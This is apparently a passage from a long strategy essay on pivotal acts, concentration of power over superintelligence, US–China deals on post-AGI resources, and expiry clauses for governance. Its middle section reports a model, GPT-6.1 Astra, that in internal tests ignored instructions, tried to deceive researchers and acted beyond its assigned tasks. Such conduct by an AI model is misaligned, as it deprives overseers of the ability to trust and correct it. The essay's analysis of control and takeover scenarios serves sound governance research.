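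John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, developed the same comparison. The world had not banned gain-of-function research, despite plenty of regulatory ideas and alarming demonstrations. He argued that AI should be harder to ban, because everyone understands why plagues are frightening, whereas the worst problems with AI are difficult to notice and there is an enormous amount of money in building it. He accepted that planning a unilateral act would cause trouble, but he thought Critch had only listed the drawbacks and should have compared how much a unilateral plan and a joint one would each reduce the chance of extinction. He guessed that a unilateral attempt was more likely to succeed by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react.

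Wentworth is right that the plans need comparing, but "several orders of magnitude" is a very strong claim and he gave no calculation for it. About a year later he said he should lose some credit for his prediction, though perhaps not much, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took a middle position. He agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but he thought a good team that happened to be able to perform one should do so, since getting that far would suggest that others were close behind and that regulation had failed. He doubted that such a norm would speed up the race, because bad people would seize power regardless and good people should be equally happy for another good team to get there first.

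Alexander's norm would work better if the teams could recognize each other as good. A developer that learns its rival has adopted the norm still has to wonder whether the rival sees it as one of the good teams, so it has the same reason for fear that Critch described.

Alexander took more seriously the danger that a team would rush ahead with an AI that was not really aligned, but he thought ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could deal with it. Let m be the chance of catastrophe from our own AI if we act today, n the same chance after another year's work, and h the chance that somebody else destroys the world during that year. Acting today is safer when

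m < h + (1 − h)n.

If m is 30 per cent and another year would reduce it to 10, we should act today only if h is above about 22 per cent. Alexander asked whether there was any reason to think that teams would get such calculations wrong in a consistent direction. There is when several teams can act. Suppose five teams estimate m independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten percentage points. On average, the most optimistic team will put m at about 18 per cent. With that estimate, it will act if it thinks h is above about 9 per cent, even though the other four may have correctly decided to wait.

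Critch returned to the subject two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that weak acts will not work, agrees with it, and treats it as a reason why no single institution should attempt the job. Many states and companies could instead each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which computer networks become much more secure and a distributed system shuts down infrastructure that seems to be running rogue AI. He says this would be safer and more practical than having one laboratory do it all, because the change could happen piece by piece and would not keep raising alarm, but he does not predict that humanity will manage it.

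Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure the authority would stay friendly to its citizens. These are fair questions, and they also apply to his own approach. An enforcer with many members might at least include people who could object when it went too far.

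Neither side has estimated how likely governments are to act in time, or how much danger a unilateral plan creates before anyone carries it out. A company could compromise by asking governments to act while keeping a unilateral option in reserve, but rivals would learn of the reserve plan and fear it, and the company would still have to decide when governments had taken too long. Yet refusing even to consider such plans would do harm if one turned out to be necessary, as a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* points out. The comment calls for serious public debate with scenarios, probabilities and fallback plans.

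### If the group kept the power

Soares would regard a group that never handed over its power as a failure. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment strategy, thinks the result might be quite good. In 2026 he debated a writer who goes by cousin_it about how risky it would be for powerful AI to obey one person or a few people. They exchanged drafts for about a month, and each revised his own statement in response to the other's.

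Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that history is a poor guide because no ruler has ever been secure. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured, and the struggle to keep power made many rulers worse. Someone with an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have nothing to fear, would have an honest adviser, and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd argues that "secure power probably purifies" because he thinks most people feel more goodwill than malice towards others, and that goodwill would come to dominate over decades or centuries of safety. He puts the probability of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent.

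Much of Herd's historical case is that cruelty under past rulers had practical causes. Russian nobles exploited their serfs mostly for money, and some disasters under dictatorships came from bad information, as when a Soviet party chief promised to triple meat production and ruined future output by slaughtering too many animals. Herd says he knows about serfdom only from asking AI models. Even if he has the history right, it explains only why rulers did harm when they had something to gain. He admits that no ruler has ever needed nothing from their subjects, so the history can't show how such a ruler would behave.

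cousin_it thinks history tells us enough. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so the difference in treatment came from how much power he had over each, and not from his character. Being useless to a ruler is no protection either, since the early United States did not need the Native Americans and drove them out. A ruler with unlimited resources might prefer to create new beings and give the resources to them. He might impose his religion. He would probably choose an AI that agreed with him, which would let him drift steadily further from reality. If there were several such rulers, the winners would tend to be those who spent least on ordinary people.

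Commenters questioned Herd's assumptions about a ruler's psychology. One called the argument wishful thinking and compared it to the claim that real dictatorship has never been tried. The commenter argued that a person who would torture others for a small profit is already evil, and that the profit motive does not excuse him. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to such a ruler, who would need only slightly more empathy than sadism.

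Another commenter's stronger point was that comfort often makes people complacent, and that moral progress tends to come from difficulties that a ruler with a superintelligence could avoid. Herd seems to assume that the ruler will eventually ask for help in becoming wiser, but he might first ask for a change to himself that ends his interest in wisdom. If the daily chance that he asks for help in becoming wiser is e, and the daily chance that he asks for the ruinous change is d, the chance that he ever improves is e / (e + d). If e and d are equal, that chance is 50%, however long he lives.

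Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent also covers very different prospects. Suppose a good outcome is worth 90 and a horrible one, with suffering on a vast scale, is worth −1,000. At a 1 per cent risk of the horrible outcome, the expected value is about 79. At 10 per cent it is −19, which is worse than extinction if extinction counts as zero.

He accepts such risks because he fears wide access to AGI more. In *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* (2024) he had argued that without a pivotal act, AGI able to improve itself will spread. Many people could then invent new weapons, and the most vicious might win by striking first. Preventing this would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to avoid. A commenter on the 2024 essay doubted that AI companies would try to block others, since that would be risky and probably illegal.

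cousin_it replies that defenses improve along with weapons, and that spreading power to the people it affects has usually gone well. He cites the end of India's great famines after independence. That example supports governments that answer to their people, but it says little about giving everyone the means to build weapons. Herd, for his part, needs only one kind of weapon to defeat every defense, though he has not shown that there will be one.

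Despite their different positions, both would rather that nobody built superintelligence yet, or that it acted on good values instead of obeying a particular person. Herd prefers a slowdown or pause if people can get one, and says his conclusions are too uncertain to bet the future on. He adds that he leans toward concentrated over widespread power because more projects mean more chances for one of them to build a misaligned superintelligence, and that without this worry he would be undecided.

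### Whether the AI would do as its operators say

A project intended to stop all others needs an AI that reliably follows instructions. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core that stays safe only while people actively maintain the right design. The AI has to be capable of killing everyone but not do so. Its operators cannot rehearse the operation, because the rest of the world would notice a series of failed attempts. Good behavior learned on safe tasks therefore has to carry over to a dangerous task the AI has never performed.

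Developers cannot yet count on their models to obey them, even in internal tests. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

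OpenAI deserves some credit, since its tests found the faults and it gave up a release. But any of these faults could ruin a pivotal act. OpenAI was also able to shelve a commercial product and carry on with its older models, but a project that expected a rival to destroy the world within six months would find it much harder to shelve the one system that might prevent that.

The break-even condition depends heavily on whether the AI does as its operators say. Let a be the chance that it does, and c the chance that the plan works if it does. The chance of success, s, is a × c, so it cannot exceed a. Suppose Soares's hand-over would work, L is 95, O is 100, and a failed attempt and a rival's catastrophe are both worth 0. If a is 0.6 and c is 0.8, acting is better only if b is above about 54 per cent. Raising a to 0.95 lowers the threshold to about 28 per cent.

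Yudkowsky would accept much worse odds. He says he would take an AGI that performed a pivotal task if it had a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. That is reasonable if you think everyone will otherwise die, but appalling if you put that risk at 10 per cent.

Under Soares's plan, an AI that always obeyed its operators would also obey them if they decided to keep their power. An AI that refused would need values that could override their orders, and those values might also lead it to refuse to perform the pivotal act. The plan therefore needs either operators who will voluntarily give up control of the world, or an AI that will help them take control and later refuse to help them keep it.

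## The case for rivals agreeing on terms early

If one project stops all others, everyone else has to trust that it will later give up its power. Rivals could avoid this problem by agreeing on terms before any of them wins. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argues for this in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026). He thinks some good deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win, though he also sees the sense in putting off lasting decisions until people know more.

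A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but nobody will sell the policy after it has struck. The United States and China may be in a similar position. Each might gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose almost everything to the other. While both believe this, each has a reason to promise the other a share of future resources in return for the same promise, but a country that has already won no longer has that reason.

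### What each side gains

In Moorhouse's example, two powers each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each has an even chance of winning. They could instead agree to take 5,000 units each.

He assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A logarithm to base 10 has this property. On that scale 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth

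½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, because 100 is 10². In general, an even gamble between two amounts is worth the same as a guaranteed amount equal to the square root of their product, because halving a number's logarithm gives the logarithm of its square root. Here, that amount is √(10,000 × 1) = 100. The even split gives each power fifty times that amount.

If the odds are uneven and the United States has a probability p of winning, its gamble is worth 4p on the logarithmic scale, the same as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. It will accept 5,000 units as long as 4p is no more than log 5,000, or about 3.7, so p can be no higher than about 92 per cent. By the same reasoning, China will accept 5,000 units as long as p is no lower than about 8 per cent. Outside that range, a deal can still suit both countries, but it has to favor the leader.

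| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Share of the total left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

Moorhouse shows that, whatever the odds are now, rivals should expect the amount left to bargain over to shrink with time. If both sides forecast sensibly, today's estimate of the leader's chance of winning is the average of the estimates they expect to have later. But a move away from even odds reduces the amount left by more than an equal move towards them adds. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, which leaves 8,409 units to bargain over, and a year of news is equally likely to move that chance to 95 or to 65 per cent. The amount left would then be 3,689 or 9,577 units, an average of about 6,633.

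The leader may still want to wait, since it expects to bargain from a stronger position later. If the two sides always divided the gains equally, a deal today would give the leader 5,789 units, but waiting a year would be worth as much to it as a guaranteed 6,503. Waiting would be worth only 2,981 to the weaker side. Together those values are less than the 10,000 units the two sides can divide today, so the weaker side can offer the leader 6,750 now and keep 3,250, which leaves both better off than waiting would.

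### How far the example can be trusted

This argument depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. A power that valued its last unit as highly as its first would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and narrowly prefer it to an even split of 5,000. Most governments probably don't value resources this way. But the rivals that first movers fear most might, such as a ruler who wanted to fill the universe with temples to himself or a misaligned AI with a goal it could always pursue further, so the deal appeals least to them.

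Moorhouse also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, which real rivals seldom do, but his example still works if both are quite overconfident. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 90 per cent, each will insist on 3,981 units, and there is still enough for both. If both are equally confident, their demands exceed the total only when each puts its chance above about 92 per cent.

The assumption that somebody will win is harder to accept, because it repeats the inevitability premise. Suppose there is an even chance that neither power would gain a decisive advantage and that each would then end up with 5,000 units anyway. Going without a deal is then worth as much to each power as a guaranteed 707 units, up from 100. Both would still prefer the deal on paper, but there is an even chance that it would bind them for centuries to a split they would have reached without it.

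Moorhouse thinks outsiders should want such a deal too. A single autocrat could impose his values on everyone and leave them nowhere else to go, whereas two systems would allow comparison, competition and moral trade, in which people with different values each concede what matters less to them. This is a reason to prefer two powers to one, but not a strong reason to settle for two. If both were autocracies with closed borders, most people would still be unable to leave. And if the United States and China were willing to cooperate on this scale, they might do better to agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely. That would leave the division of the future to people who understood more about it.

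### Making the deal hold

A power that is confident it could take everything has a strong motive to break the deal, and no higher authority can stop it. Sanctions and a bad reputation matter little to a state about to control everyone who might punish it. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier agreements throughout history. Moorhouse considers several remedies, which the powers could combine.

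Rivals could grow in step, with each watching the other and retaliating against small violations. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons relied on a similar arrangement, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. For this to work, each side must be able to see what the other has, both must care enough about the future, and no single act of cheating can be decisive. Suppose a year of cooperation is worth 10 to each side, the first year of cheating brings 30, and each later year of retaliation is worth only 2. Neither side gains by cheating as long as it values next year at least 71 per cent as much as this one. But if cheating brings permanent victory, the cheater gets 30 every year, and cheating is the better choice however much each side values the future.

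Each power could leave the other a way to disable its AI systems, so that cheating would not be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defenses so that both sides stayed vulnerable. Moorhouse still worries that a power could secretly assemble what it needed to break away. If capability were doubling every month, a power that cheated on an agreed standstill for two months would be four times as capable as its rival.

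A more modest deal could be negotiated in stages. The powers might first divide only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and promise to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Moorhouse suggests this may have made the treaty possible. But whichever side is stronger when talks resume will get better terms, so each loses much of its insurance against becoming the weaker side. Both might also race for the stronger position as the date approaches, and the first deal could collapse before it expires.

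AI might let the powers commit themselves more firmly to a deal. Each could hand the decision to retaliate to AI systems that would do so even when retaliation no longer served a purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system applied the same idea to nuclear weapons, but AI could scale the response to the violation. A power could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. For either arrangement to work, the rival has to know what the systems would do. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, and a rival's inspectors would have less access and more reason for suspicion. A system that retaliated by mistake could also start the conflict it was supposed to deter.

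Finally, the two powers could build an enforcer together. Moorhouse imagines an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that both sides designed. In the past, any force strong enough for the job would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. He hopes AI controllers could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. He also suggests the powers could merge some functions, as European states did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, so that each would depend on the other. But a joint enforcer would have the decisive advantage that the deal was supposed to deny both powers. If its designers made a mistake in its instructions, neither government would be strong enough to correct it.

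He is "more hopeful than not" that some combination would work, though he thinks officials might find the best mechanisms too strange and untested to rely on. Balanced growth and staged treaties have a track record, but only from a period when neither side could win outright in a few months. Nobody has built any of the AI-based methods, which are designed for the danger of such a quick win.

### South Africa's binding principles

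South Africa's last white government made a deal with its successors before they took power, and the deal held. In the negotiations that ended apartheid, the ruling National Party knew it would lose a free election to the African National Congress (ANC). It feared that the new majority would write a constitution to suit itself, seize white people's property, dismiss civil servants and prosecute officials of the old regime. The ANC insisted that an elected assembly write the constitution.

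In 1993 the parties agreed to adopt a new constitution in two stages. An interim constitution would govern the country through the election of April 1994, after which the elected assembly would have two years to adopt a final text. That text had to comply with a list of constitutional principles, 34 by the time of the vote, which the assembly could not alter. A new Constitutional Court would decide whether it did.

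The National Party had hoped for a permanent share of power but got a government of national unity for up to five years. In that government, any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president. Civil servants kept their jobs and pensions, a bill of rights protected property, and the interim constitution promised amnesty for political crimes. The principles also required independent courts, entrenched rights and real powers for the provinces.

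In May 1996 about 86 per cent of the assembly's members voted for a final text, but in September the court refused to certify it. The judges found, among other faults, that the text gave the provinces substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution, made the bill of rights too easy to amend, and did too little to protect the independence of the auditor-general. The court had no army to enforce its ruling, and unelected negotiators had written the terms it applied, but the elected majority complied. The assembly amended the text, and the court certified it in December.

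This is encouraging for anyone who wants rivals to bind each other in advance, but it differs somewhat from Moorhouse's example, in which the parties insure themselves against an unknown winner. Almost everybody expected the ANC to win, and the parties agreed because neither could govern without the other. The old government still had the army and the civil service, while the ANC had the support of most people. A new government that defied the court would also have frightened off investors and might have ended the peace. A state with an obedient superintelligence might not need anything from the losing side.

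The principles that bound the drafters also lost their force once the court certified the constitution, and parliament can now amend most of the text with a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly. The outgoing side settled for firm guarantees during the handover and ordinary constitutional protection afterwards, which is much less than a permanent division of resources.

### Deciding before anyone is wise enough

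Moorhouse's main objection to his own proposal is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them. He worries that they would later see that their reasoning had been bad even given what they knew at the time. Someone who insures a house that never burns down may regret the expense, but buying the insurance was still sensible. A government, however, might sign away resources because it could not yet imagine wanting them, or because of a moral mistake that a few more years of thought would have exposed.

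He has the same worry about private deals. Individuals could bet part of their future wealth on whether resources in space become private property, or on whether long reflection by AI systems supports moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In the 1990s, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. After AGI, people who made such a mistake might be unable to earn the money back by working.

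His safeguards are mostly meant for deals of this kind. A test could exclude people who do not understand what they are signing. Courts already release parties from contracts made under duress or through certain mistakes. He would go further and let judges, or an agreed future AI model, void deals if the reasoning behind them was clearly poor at the time. A cap could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. He admits that none of these safeguards is foolproof and that they would also block some good deals.

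Some of this is difficult to apply to superpowers. Nobody can make two governments take a test to show that they understand a deal. The nearest equivalent is ratification after public debate, which takes time and works only where a legislature is free to refuse. A rule for voiding the deal would tempt the winner to claim that the deal had been a mistake, so the two sides would have to agree on who judges such claims, and by what standard, while they were still equals.

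A cap looks more promising. Suppose the powers guaranteed each other 1,000 of the 10,000 units and left the other 8,000 to whoever won. The winner would have 9,000 units and the loser 1,000, so by the square-root rule each side's prospect is worth √(9,000 × 1,000) = 3,000 guaranteed units. On the logarithmic scale, that is almost nine tenths of the improvement that a full even split would bring, and the deal fixes only a fifth of the resources. However, the more a deal leaves to the winner, the less a balance of power protects it. Here the winner would be nine times as strong as the loser, who would have to rely on the winner's word or an enforcer to keep its 1,000 units.

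### Who is left out

Moorhouse compares these deals to any other voluntary commitment, in which the parties improve their prospects and "nobody else is hurt". That is true in his example, because with or without a deal, the two powers end up with all 10,000 units and everyone else gets nothing.

Outside the example, other countries might have kept some resources if the United States and China had made no deal. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that neither power would have come to dominate, and that the rest of the world would then have held 40 per cent of all resources. A deal that divides everything between the two powers takes an expected 12 per cent of all resources from the rest of the world. The more likely it is that neither would have dominated, the larger this expected loss.

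Spain and Portugal made a deal like this in 1494. The Treaty of Tordesillas divided newly found lands between them along a line through the Atlantic, without consulting the people who lived there. The treaty helped the two rivals avoid a war, but France, England and the Dutch, who had not signed it, later ignored it.

Governments outside the two leading countries already see the danger. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) reports a call for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together, which warns that countries unable to build or train their own leading models will have to choose "between dependence and weakness". If these economies succeeded, they would have something to bargain with, but they would also add another competitor to the race, and a deal among three or more parties is harder to strike and to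 police. The two powers could instead reserve a share for everyone else from the start. At even odds they would give up little by doing so, because each needs only slightly more than 100 units to do better than it would without a deal.

### How far governments have got

No agreement that governments have signed so far divides future resources or makes anything permanent. The broadest recent agreement among governments and AI companies is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted. Signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to share warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to keep the ability to shut down their models and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support independent testing.

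The published lists of signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks force. Even stricter terms could not have restrained the race between the United States and China, the two leading powers, because neither signed.

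In Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). By contrast, Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that the US would press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies, ahead of their December summit in Miami.

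The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, though President Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

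These steps could help each side see what the other has, which is the first requirement of balanced growth, but so far they help only a little. A government can learn through an incident channel that something has gone wrong in the other country's laboratories, but for a deal on future resources it would need to know how fast those laboratories are advancing.

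## The case for keeping anyone from locking in the future

A deal between two great powers, even one that is fair to both, still settles the future for everyone else. Some people would prefer that nobody settle it, including themselves. MacAskill takes this view in the passage that Schliesser reproduces, ranking "transparently removing the risk" of lock-in above a victory for good values. If developers can see that nobody is about to lock in the future, they have less reason to try to do it first, so he hopes they will not skimp on precautions against an AI takeover or use military force to stay ahead.

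### Why a promise is not enough

The argument works best when each side fears the other's terms more than it wants to impose its own. Suppose two powers each value an open future at 100, a future under their own terms at 80 and a future under the other's terms at 20. If both try to fix terms, each has an even chance of succeeding, so the expected value for each is 50. Let r be one power's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 100r + 20(1 − r) and trying to fix terms is worth 80r + 50(1 − r), so holding back is better when r is above 0.6. A power that sees a 50% chance of the other holding back will therefore try to fix terms, even though both prefer an open future.

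A promise does little to raise r, the chance that a rival is honest, because a rival that planned to break the promise would make it too. Inspection can raise r more. Suppose r starts at 0.5, and an honest rival would always let inspectors into its data centers, while a dishonest one would do so only a fifth of the time. If the rival lets them in, r rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent.

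MacAskill suggests, in his list of proposals for Forethought, that governments could verify a slowdown by tracking computing power or AI researchers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated project to develop technology for checking compliance with possible future agreements. But better software is much harder to detect than additional chips, and MacAskill concedes that it alone might produce massive gains in capability. Inspectors could truthfully report that a data center had not grown while the systems inside it became far more powerful. He counts on spies to notice a sudden acceleration.

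Proof that one side will not lock in the future also does not stop a rival that prefers its own rule to an open future. If a ruler values a future under his own creed at 120, more than he values an open one, locking it in is better for him whatever he believes about the other side. Someone has to make lock-in difficult for him, which is the purpose of most of MacAskill's proposals.

### Measures that buy time

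MacAskill starts with the risk of autocracy, drawing on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. He warns that AI systems could be loyal, perhaps secretly, to one leader instead of an institution, or that a small group could have exclusive access to the abilities needed for a coup. He would require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and would limit even senior executives' access to it. Governments would get their military AI from several providers, and several branches of government would oversee it. If our developer adopted such rules and let outsiders check them, rivals would have some reason to believe its directors when they said they did not plan to take over.

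MacAskill would also delay large claims on resources in space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that seized much of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Almost all the other resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. His suggestions range from informal norms to outright bans, and some would take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. He thinks a new space law could include a clause making claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement, and that the clause would meet little resistance.

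The lack of resistance is a good reason to act early, since governments lose little by giving up what they don't expect to have. But a trigger of 1 per cent might be too late. If the space economy then doubled every six months while Earth's stood still, it would overtake Earth's in about three years and four months, which is less time than Intelsat's members took to renegotiate their satellite agreement.

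Slowing the intelligence explosion would delay many such decisions at once. Governments could require safety tests for any AI used in AI development, limit how many chips or power stations anyone builds each year, or keep people involved in decisions that AI could make faster. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would want to avoid an economy that doubled every six months, because the people who hold power now have the most to lose from a new order. That seems plausible if they believe such growth is coming, but officials who doubt it have little reason to give up any growth now.

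One of his methods is to help a leading country get far enough ahead to slow down. This conflicts with the purpose of the list because it risks creating a dominant power that could lock in the future. He prefers versions in which several companies within a country share the lead, several democracies share it, or the project is fully global.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Finally, MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire after a period such as 20 years unless people reauthorize them, especially where nobody yet knows enough to decide well. His examples include the rights of AI systems and the use of space.

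Thomas Jefferson argued against binding future generations before the United States had a Bill of Rights. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but may not burden their successors. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing a fortune from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", with interest starting 19 years later, and argued that the next generation would owe nothing.

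Using a French mortality table, Jefferson calculated that half of the people aged 21 or over at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he argued, most of the adults who could have agreed to a debt, a law or a constitution are dead, and enforcing it is "an act of force and not of right".

He anticipated the objection that later generations could simply repeal laws they disliked. He argued that repeal would be an adequate substitute for expiry only if a majority could always get its way, which factions, bribery and unequal representation prevent. With an expiry rule, the people who want to keep a law have to overcome these obstacles, rather than the people who want to end it.

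In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, Madison replied that a government with a fixed end date might leave the country temporarily without any government. He argued that frequent revision would breed factions and weaken respect for old institutions. If property laws lapsed, he expected "the most violent struggles" between people who wanted to revive them and those who wanted to change them, and he expected property to lose value as the date approached. He also thought the living owed something for what the dead had built or defended, such as a country they had borrowed money to save from conquest. He proposed treating the absence of open dissent as consent to existing laws.

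Madison's inference is much weaker when dissent is dangerous or useless, as it would be under the AI-enforced regimes that worry MacAskill. Yet Madison was right that some laws work because people can rely on them. He still hoped legislators would remember Jefferson's principle and be less inclined to impose unjust burdens on their successors.

Jefferson's arithmetic also depends on people dying. If the rulers or AI systems that agreed to a law never died, his method would never produce an expiry date. MacAskill's fixed number of years avoids this problem. He also mentions measuring the term by the amount of computation done, which would account for AI systems thinking faster than people. But if they thought a hundred times as fast, a 20-year term measured in their time would end after 73 days, leaving human voters little time to debate a constitution before it expired.

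### Intelsat's interim terms

The satellite project Intelsat is MacAskill's example of a temporary agreement that worked. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how far ahead the United States was in 1964. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realized they couldn't. They accepted terms that gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed some votes from other members, however, and the United States promised in return to negotiate new terms later.

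Everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United States gave up later influence in exchange for speed and control over the early technical choices. The definitive terms, which took effect in 1973, capped its vote at 40 per cent, and the American company that managed the system lost that role after a transition.

The interim agreement stayed in force until new terms replaced it, rather than expiring. Its text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required a report on a permanent system by January 1969 and required the United States to convene a conference within three months of receiving it. The parties were to aim for a successor by 1 January 1970. The interim agreement also fixed some principles in advance, including that every party to the new agreement would have a say in general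 policy.

Keeping the interim terms in force until they were replaced avoided the gap in government that Madison feared, but it rewarded delay. The members missed their target by about three years, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime. Whoever likes the existing terms gains leverage when a law continues until replaced, just as whoever is happy to have no law gains leverage when a law lapses. If an AGI project's interim terms already favored its leader, the Intelsat rule could make them permanent without anyone voting for that.

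### What an expiry date does to the case for acting first

A believable expiry date makes acting first easier to justify. In an earlier example, a permanent settlement was worth 60, an open future was worth 100 and the first mover had an 80 per cent chance of success. Acting first was better only if the chance of a rival's lock-in exceeded 52 per cent.

Suppose instead that the first mover's terms expire. Let k be the chance that the future is still open when they do. If it is not, assume the strongest party rewrites the terms and leaves a future worth 20. Ignoring the years before expiry, the settlement is worth 100k + 20(1 − k). If k is 0.9, the settlement is worth 92 and the threshold for acting falls to about 26 per cent. If k is 0.5, it is worth 60, no better than the permanent one. If k is 0.3, the threshold is about 65 per cent.

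So a first mover has a strong incentive to call its measures temporary, whether or not they are. But if rivals' terms also expire, acting first is less urgent. If a rival's terms and a failed attempt are each worth 70 instead of 0, the 26 per cent threshold goes back up to about 41 per cent.

The main threat to k is that one party may be much stronger at renewal than when it signed. Intelsat's renegotiation went against the United States partly because its lead was shrinking and it needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. Forethought concedes that the United States may refuse a similar bargain over AGI if it expects its dominance to grow. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage. Soares's handover from an emergency group to the rest of humanity has the same weakness.

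Rivals who expect the strongest party to write the next terms will also race to be strongest on the renewal date. Madison worried that uncertainty would do more damage to property as the deadline approached, and the same worry applies here to armies and data centers. The parties could fix the voting rules for renewal at the start, so that extra strength gave them less influence. Intelsat's parties did something like this when they guaranteed every member a say. But some institution would have to outlast the agreement to keep a much stronger party from overriding those rules at renewal.

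### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill calls this problem "the lock-in paradox" in a passage of *What We Owe the Future* that *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes. He says people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent "a more thorough-going lock-in of values". If they did nothing, he argues, cultural evolution would decide the outcome, and the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress the rest. He therefore wants to protect certain forms of free speech and, according to Reason, "fairly free migration". He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

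In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein explains that MacAskill's central metaphor for an open future is molten glass, which each generation should keep fluid. Glass stays molten only while someone keeps the furnace going, and whoever keeps the future open would likewise have some power over it.

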